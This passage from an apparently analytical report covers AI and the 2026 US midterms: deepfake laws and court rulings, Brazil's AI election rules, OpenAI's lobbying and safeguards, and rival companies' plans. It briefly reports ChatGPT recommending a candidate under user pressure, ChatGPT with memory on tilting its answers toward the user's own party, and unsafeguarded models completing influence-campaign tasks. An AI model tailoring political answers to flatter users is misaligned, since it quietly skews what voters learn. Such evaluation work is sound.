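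Federal campaign finance law generally overrides state rules on federal elections, and S. 1213 doesn't specify whether those state deepfake laws would still apply. If courts decided they didn't, voters in states with stricter laws could have less protection in a Senate race than in a race for governor.

### How courts have treated state deepfake laws

The US Constitution's First Amendment very strongly protects political speech, including many false statements. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means the government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work.

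| State law | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Let anyone who received deceptive election media sue | Unconstitutional (August 2025); the state can't enforce it against the people who sued |
| California AB 2655 | Made platforms remove fakes of candidates that users reported near an election | Struck down (August 2025) because it conflicts with federal law |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Made it a crime to distribute deceptive election media recklessly | Unconstitutional (January 2026); the state can't enforce it |
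| Minnesota's 2023 law | Makes it a crime to share a deepfake meant to influence an election in the 90 days before it | Still in force during a lawsuit; no ruling on whether it is constitutional |

Kohls and the satirical site The Babylon Bee were among those who challenged AB 2839. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The state had cited robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told people not to vote.

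AB 2839 failed in court because it was much broader than necessary. It covered media that was merely likely to harm a candidate, but not fakes that flattered one. It also required satirists to add a disclaimer that could fill the whole screen, which the court said "would kill the joke". California already had laws on defamation, privacy and copyright, and the court suggested narrower options, such as targeting false statements about when and where to vote or letting only candidates who suffered harm sue.

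At the hearing, California's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video that had started the dispute. That strengthened the case against the law, because satirists will probably avoid making some legal videos if the state can't tell which ones are illegal.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the example of Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels" but held back because of Act 191. The state conceded that the law covered even a private message that only one person saw. The court also found the law too vague, because speakers had to guess whether a post risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute,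 a think tank, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire.

The other California law, AB 2655, applied to platforms instead of speakers. X was among its challengers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). In its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the same California court relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress could make an exception to Section 230, but S. 1213 doesn't, so Reyes probably couldn't sue a platform that left the fake video up.

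Minnesota's law has survived so far for procedural reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to suspend the law in February 2026 because Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Kohls's video, waited 16 months to ask. The court also found that Kohls had no standing to sue because the ban didn't cover his video. X had a setback in its own case in December 2025, when a judge found that the company hadn't shown the law could harm it, according to Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. HLLI's *Kohls v. Ellison* adds that the appeals court refused to rehear Kohls's case, which may now proceed alongside X's.

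### The supporters' reply

Supporters of these laws argue that corrections and defamation suits come too late. A defamation case can take years, while a fake that appears two days before an election does its damage immediately. Prokerala's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026) quotes Schiff's warning that AI will keep getting better at "blurring the lines between fact and fiction". An expert for California and Hawaii testified that deepfakes are realistic, stick in people's minds and spread too quickly for governments to counter.

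The plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii replied that written misinformation also sticks and spreads quickly, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces its reach. This is a good argument against treating AI media as a completely separate problem, but it doesn't show that a correction can reach enough voters over a single weekend.

The California court also relied on evidence that Grok and X's user-written Community Notes were already fact-checking on a large scale. The claim about Grok looks weak, because chatbots did badly at recognising fake election images in the Brennan Center's tests.

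Education is a slower alternative. Hawaii's own expert agreed that better media literacy would help people spot deepfakes, but thought it would cost more than a ban. The Hawaii court rejected cost as a justification, because the First Amendment doesn't let a state restrict speech just to save money.

S. 1213 avoids several faults in the California and Hawaii laws. Only candidates can sue, they need strong evidence, and satire needs no label. The bill also covers only people who act knowingly, while Hawaii's law covered recklessness.

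S. 1213 is weak in that it doesn't define "materially" or require proof of actual harm. It covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, but candidates are unlikely to sue over a fake that helps them. The Hawaii court found similarly that enforcement of Act 191 would probably target only critical content. S. 1213 would have a better chance in court than either state law, but it would still face strict scrutiny and could easily lose. A narrow ban on lies about voting dates and places would be legally safer and would cover the false poster that S. 1213 misses.

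### Brazil's rules bind AI companies directly

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court writes detailed campaign rules itself, so it didn't have to wait for its Congress. It introduced AI rules for the 2024 local elections and expanded them in March 2026 for that year's general election. They bind three groups:

- **Candidates, parties and campaigns** must label AI-generated campaign material. They may not use deepfake audio or video to help or harm a candidate, even with the permission of the person shown. Serious violations can cost candidates their registration or, if they have already won, their office.
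- **Social media platforms** can be liable if they don't promptly remove certain illegal material.
- **AI providers** may not let their systems recommend candidates, even when a user asks.

The March changes also banned new AI-generated content showing candidates or other public figures from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The ban was meant to stop fakes that appear too late for anyone to correct, the problem S. 1213 handles worst.

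A fake video of a rival would be illegal under either system, but in Brazil the electoral court can order a platform to remove it. Copies shared by people who don't know the video is fake are therefore much less of an obstacle, because the court doesn't have to prove what the sharer knew. The Brazilian rules also cover fabricated campaign material that threatens the integrity of the election, so a campaign couldn't use a fake picture of ballot stuffing even if no candidate appeared in it.

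The rule for AI providers is the biggest difference for OpenAI. Before Georgia's primary, ChatGPT suggested a candidate to a voter who kept asking. That answer would have broken Brazil's election rules. OpenAI treats unjustified refusals as a form of political bias, but in Brazil it has to refuse requests to recommend a candidate.

Much of this would probably be unconstitutional in the US. Banning a deepfake that its subject has approved, for example, restricts speech that may not deceive anyone. Brazil's broader rules also give the court more power over political speech. If it mistakenly removes a post in the last three days of a campaign, the harm is as hard to undo as the harm from a successful fake.

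### OpenAI's other positions on AI law

OpenAI has sometimes supported laws that would bind it. In 2024 it backed AB 3211, a California bill that would have required AI companies to mark their content. The bill didn't pass, but OpenAI's support for it is better evidence of a commitment to transparency than its endorsement of S. 1213.

OpenAI has been much less willing to accept state safety rules for its most advanced models. In 2024, it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It argued that the federal government should set such rules. In March 2025, it asked the White House to shield companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government from many state AI laws. OpenAI argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down and burden small ones most. Critics reply that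 Congress has passed very little AI legislation, so removing state laws could leave companies with hardly any rules.

### The super PAC Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025, supports candidates from both parties who favour national AI rules over separate state ones. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress.

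OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave the group about $25 million in 2025, though OpenAI itself is not a listed funder. The other main funder is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Smaller backers include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025. The Brockmans also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

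OpenAI says that Brockman's donations are personal and that the company itself doesn't give to super PACs. Critics are unconvinced, because Brockman helps run the company and the main goal of Leading the Future, a national framework that limits state AI laws, closely matches OpenAI's own. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* goes further and calls the group "OpenAI's super PAC". OpenAI doesn't supply the group's money, but it is reasonable to count the group as part of OpenAI's political influence. Anthropic's role is plainer, because it gave $20 million directly to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI rules, in February 2026.

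The Model Republic article, by Tyler Johnston, also describes Acutus, an anonymous news site that published articles attacking critics of the AI industry. The investigation began when a supposed Acutus reporter, "Michael Chen", emailed an advocacy group about an AI bill in Tennessee. Johnston found no sign that Chen existed. An AI text detector classified 69% of the site's 94 articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's public code also contained a field to hold background information for "the AI to use" when writing each story.

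This is strong evidence that AI wrote most of the articles, but it is less certain who paid for them. Johnston reports links between the site and Targeted Victory, a political consulting firm that works with the super PAC Leading the Future, but says only that the super PAC "appears" to be funding the site. If so, OpenAI's president was helping to fund a group that used an invented reporter, six months before OpenAI exposed Iranian operators for inventing seven journalists.

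## How the plan compares with OpenAI's 2024 policies and other companies' plans

Congress has passed no law on AI in elections, so OpenAI set its own rules in both 2024 and 2026. In 2024 it mostly sent voters to other websites and refused risky requests. In 2026 it let ChatGPT answer more election questions itself and allowed more uses, with conditions.

### OpenAI's rules in 2024

OpenAI published its first election policies on 15 January 2024 and added to them during the year. It partnered on voting information with the National Association of Secretaries of State, which runs CanIVote.org. When Americans asked ChatGPT where or how to vote, it directed them to that site, which links voters to their state's election pages. Before that year's European Parliament election, ChatGPT similarly directed voters to the parliament's official site. From 5 November, anyone who asked it for US election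 results saw a message suggesting they check the Associated Press, Reuters or their election board.

The image generator in ChatGPT at the time, DALL·E, declined requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. OpenAI also banned three kinds of product that developers might build on its models:

- applications for political campaigning or lobbying
- chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates, or institutions, such as local governments
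- applications that keep people from voting, for example by misstating who is eligible or claiming that a vote is meaningless

Dean.Bot broke the rules on both campaigning and impersonation.

By May 2024, OpenAI was already attaching C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images. That month it joined the steering committee of C2PA, the group behind the standard, and gave researchers early access to a separate tool for recognising DALL·E images. It also endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, so its support for the bill in 2026 wasn't new.

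### What OpenAI reported after the 2024 election

OpenAI published results on 8 November 2024, three days after the vote. In the month before the election, about 1 million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org. The message about the AP and Reuters appeared in about 2 million responses on election day and the day after. OpenAI also estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests in that month for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz.

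Those figures show that the safeguards were in use, but not how well they worked. A response that mentions CanIVote.org doesn't help a voter who never opens the site. The 250,000 refusals include refusals of harmless requests, such as one for a birthday card with Biden on it. OpenAI also didn't estimate how many requests got through, so the refusal rate is unknown. It would be 99% if ChatGPT made 2,500 pictures by mistake, but only 50% if it made 250,000.

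### The two plans side by side

The 2026 column includes the October update and related OpenAI policies.

| Safeguard | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to vote | Sent Americans to CanIVote.org | Answers with Democracy Works data and official links | Replaced |
| Results | Suggested the AP, Reuters or an election board | Shows AP vote counts after polls close | Replaced |
| Pictures of real politicians | Refused them | Allows some, with an opt-out and a ban on deceptive use | Loosened |
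| Pictures of election interference | Had no published rule for this type of image | Draws cartoons | Added |
| Marks on images | Attached C2PA metadata | Adds a watermark and a public checking page | Strengthened |
| Campaign use | Banned applications for campaigning and lobbying | Bans scaled campaign messaging but allows office work | Loosened, at least in wording |
| Chatbots posing as candidates | Banned them explicitly | Relies on broader rules about campaign chatbots and people's likenesses | Dropped as a separate election promise |
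| Discouraging people from voting | Banned it | Bans it | Kept |
| Recommending candidates | Aimed never to, even on request | Promises objectivity "by default, with the user in control" | Loosened in wording |
| Political ads | Had no ads in ChatGPT | Bans political ads | Added |
| Covert influence operations | Investigated and reported them | Investigates and reports them | Kept |
| Security tools for election bodies | Announced none | Offers them free to manufacturers and state authorities | Added |
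| Federal bills | Endorsed the deepfake bill | Endorses that bill and the guidelines bill | One added |

In 2024, a Texan who followed ChatGPT's link to CanIVote.org got the registration deadline from the state's own site. In 2026, ChatGPT stated the deadline itself, which made OpenAI responsible for the wording. However, ChatGPT could already give wrong answers alongside the link in 2024.

Dropping the 2024 rule against depicting real people is harder to defend. The rule would have stopped the fake picture of Holt taking cash if ChatGPT had applied it consistently, though it also blocked a lot of legitimate satire.

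The campaigning rule may have changed more in wording than in practice, since OpenAI was already describing scaled use as the problem in 2023. OpenAI said it imposed the 2024 ban because it didn't yet know how effective its tools might be at personalised persuasion, and that it would keep the ban "until we know more". Researchers now know more, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results support keeping the ban on tailored messages.

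OpenAI's 2026 plan offered little outside the US. For Brazil, OpenAI promised vote counts but no Brazilian source for voting rules. For other countries, it offered only better web search.

### What other companies promised

In June, Bernard compared the election plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and described the measures some other companies had in place. The table covers the same points for OpenAI's main rivals as of June.

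| Company | Voting information | AI-generated media | Political neutrality | Election security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A banner linking to TurboVote | Doesn't make images, audio or video | Tests its models and publishes the method | Nothing specific to elections |
| Google | Links to official sources | SynthID and C2PA | Not in its election statement | General programmes open to election bodies |
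| Meta | Nothing for its chatbot | Labels on AI ads, and C2PA to identify users' AI posts | Not in its election statement | Extra account protection for public figures |
| Microsoft | No 2026 update | No 2026 update | No 2026 update | No 2026 update |
| xAI | No clear election policy | No clear election policy | No clear election policy | No clear election policy |

Microsoft's commitments before the 2024 elections included work on C2PA and help with protecting election infrastructure. Bernard, citing the San Francisco Standard, said xAI's chatbot Grok would "happily endorse candidates". Perplexity's 2024 election hub was no longer running.

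**Anthropic** gave much more detail about its testing than OpenAI did in its election plan. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes testing two Claude models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. The models did worse in simulated conversations where a user worked towards an influence operation step by step, scoring 94% and 90%.

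Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign on their own. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were on. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. OpenAI's plan contained no comparable test. Anthropic used its own questions and scoring in its tests, but it published the dataset for its neutrality test, so other researchers can repeat that test.

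Anthropic has changed its policy on campaigning more than OpenAI has. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) banned using the company's products for political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's 2026 tests treat requests to create campaign content as legitimate, while its policy bans deceptive campaigns. A fundraising email to 100,000 of Reyes's supporters would therefore probably be allowed with Claude but not with ChatGPT. Anthropic's distinction seems better, because an honest email doesn't become deceptive when more people receive it, but it leaves more room for tailored persuasion.

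**Google** relied mostly on its existing rules for search, advertising and YouTube. It had an advantage in marking AI-generated content because it created SynthID, which it apparently applies to text as well as images, audio and video. YouTube had also given politicians access to its tool for detecting imitations of people's likenesses. But Bernard found no discussion of election safeguards to keep Gemini or Google's media generators from making deceptive content. **Meta's** statement had the same gap. It covered what people post on Facebook and Instagram but not what they make with Meta AI.

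### How the plans changed by November

Like OpenAI, Anthropic switched from referring voters to other sources to answering their questions itself. Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) reported in mid-October that Claude would provide state-specific voting details from Democracy Works and current election results. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) dated the change to later that month, so it came no earlier than OpenAI's and probably missed the same registration deadlines.

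ChatGPT and its rival Claude therefore use the same supplier for voting rules. Election offices can correct a mistake more easily because they have to contact only one organisation. But one wrong entry could reach users of both chatbots, and comparing the two answers wouldn't expose the error.

Google offered AI overviews for some election questions, depending partly on the language of the question, according to research by Kevin Greene of Princeton that Bode and Groome describe. In a quick test in June, however, Bernard found that Google's default search still left AI content out of election results, while Gemini and the AI Mode in search answered.

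The lack of published limits on Google's and Meta's image generators looked more serious by October, when Ahmed and Doyle found that both companies' tools had become more likely to make fake election images when asked. Neither Microsoft nor xAI appears to have published an election plan between June and the vote.

On paper, OpenAI's plan was the broadest of the group by November, as the only one that combined voting data, live vote counts, limits on election images and security tools designed for election bodies. Anthropic's plan was better documented. Breadth also partly depends on what each company sells, since Anthropic has no image generator to restrict.

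### What a voluntary commitment is worth

All these plans are public promises that no election law requires, and a company can reword or withdraw its promises at any time. Regulators can sometimes act against a company that deceives its customers, but a promise to "continue to refine" web search is too vague to enforce. If someone notices that a company has broken such a promise, the main penalty is bad publicity.

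Twenty companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and X, signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. They promised to develop ways of tracing AI content, try to detect deceptive election media on their platforms, and be open with the public about their policies. The accord had no numerical targets or penalties. Sen. Mark Warner's office called it a "high-level roadmap" in *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments to Combat* (2024).

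Three months later, Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for specifics in letters to every company that had signed, according to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*.

OpenAI followed through on some of the accord's aims in 2024. It attached C2PA metadata, tested a detection tool with researchers and published three reports on influence operations. Other companies' follow-through was weaker. LinkedIn, Google, Meta and TikTok all signed, but two years later an audit by Indicator found that their platforms still left many AI-generated posts unlabelled. The audit wasn't limited to election content, so it is only indirect evidence of whether they met the accord's aims.

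On 16 March 2026 Warner wrote to 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, MeriTalk reported. In the letters, Warner (2026) described voluntary efforts as "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation" but also as some of the only meaningful protections available before the midterms. He asked developers of AI media tools to:

- attach traceable marks, including prominent visible watermarks
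- require companies that resell their tools to do the same
- share detection methods with platforms and news organisations
- give journalists and civil society groups a fast way to check suspicious media
- let victims of impersonation report it
- look for impersonation campaigns and contact the victims promptly

OpenAI's plan, published ten weeks later, met some of these requests. It covered hidden marks and a public checking page, and OpenAI later let platforms send images to its checking service automatically. The plan didn't promise prominent visible watermarks on images, warnings to people whom users impersonate, or a fast channel for journalists, though the checking page partly makes up for the missing channel.

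Warner's list is useful because it turns a broad promise into items that outsiders can check. In June, Verified Voting went further in its *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026), asking companies for regular transparency reports and a commitment to the Munich accord in future elections. OpenAI mentioned neither the accord nor Warner's letter in its May plan or October update.

### Which promises outsiders can check

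Some of OpenAI's promises are easy to test because users can see the results. Others concern events that only OpenAI can see, and most involve both.

| Promise | What outsiders can test | What depends on OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Voting information | Whether answers match election offices' rules | How often ChatGPT used the Democracy Works data |
| Vote counts | Whether ChatGPT's numbers match the AP's at the time | How often users saw an outdated count |
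| Election images | Whether new requests produce cartoons | How many realistic images got through |
| Marks on images | Whether the marks are present and survive edits | How many marked images people made |
| Political neutrality | Whether answers to a set of questions lean one way | Whether answers lean in ordinary conversations |
| Campaign messages | Whether ChatGPT writes them on request | How many campaigns lost access |
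| Political ads | Whether users see any | How many ads OpenAI rejected |
| Influence operations | Whether the named sites and posts exist | How many operations OpenAI investigated |
| Security tools | What recipients choose to reveal | Who accepted them and how many flaws they fixed |

Even the testable promises, such as neutrality, take careful work to check. Just before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project tested neutrality in real accounts by recruiting 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. From 31 October to 3 November, each user asked the same election questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The repeats let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ChatGPT's normal variation. Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then scored each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans)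 without being told whether memory was on.

With memory on, ChatGPT's answers shifted towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The shift came from what the answers emphasised; their tone and sources did not differ substantially. ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

The effect is small, the results are preliminary, and the AI judges may share blind spots with the model they scored. But a voter who gets a slightly friendlier account of their own party can't tell, since they see only one version, and OpenAI's own bias test isn't designed to find it.

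About seven months before the midterms, lawmakers asked AI companies in a separate letter whether they had audited their models' answers about federal candidates and would release the findings before November, MeriTalk reported. The lawmakers also wanted a procedure for correcting factual errors that campaigns or elected officials identify. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an audit of its models' answers about candidates.

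### What the companies have published since the midterms

Anthropic reported in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, published on 3 December 2026, that about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on election day and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting. The share about elections or voting was about ten times the 0.51% that Anthropic reported in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), based on a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week in mid-October.

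Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, where voters have less information. Outside testers could not have found this, because they don't see what real users ask. The finding also suggests that accuracy matters most in low-profile races, which have the fewest good sources.

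Anthropic reported that misuse remained rare. In its October figure, 0.002% of conversations, or one in 50,000, broke its election rules. That is about five conversations in a sample of 250,000, so the estimate is rough. It also excludes any misuse that Anthropic's system failed to recognise.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any results on the midterms by 5 December, whereas in 2024 it published results three days after the election. Its October report on the Russian and Iranian operations was more specific about misuse than anything in Anthropic's election posts, but it came out almost four weeks before election day.

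Publishing totals again, as in 2024, would help a little, but rates would be much more useful. OpenAI could publish the share of voting questions that ChatGPT answered with Democracy Works data, the share of those answers that staff found to be wrong, and the share of requests for realistic election images that got past the cartoon rule. These figures wouldn't expose users' conversations or help anyone evade the safeguards.
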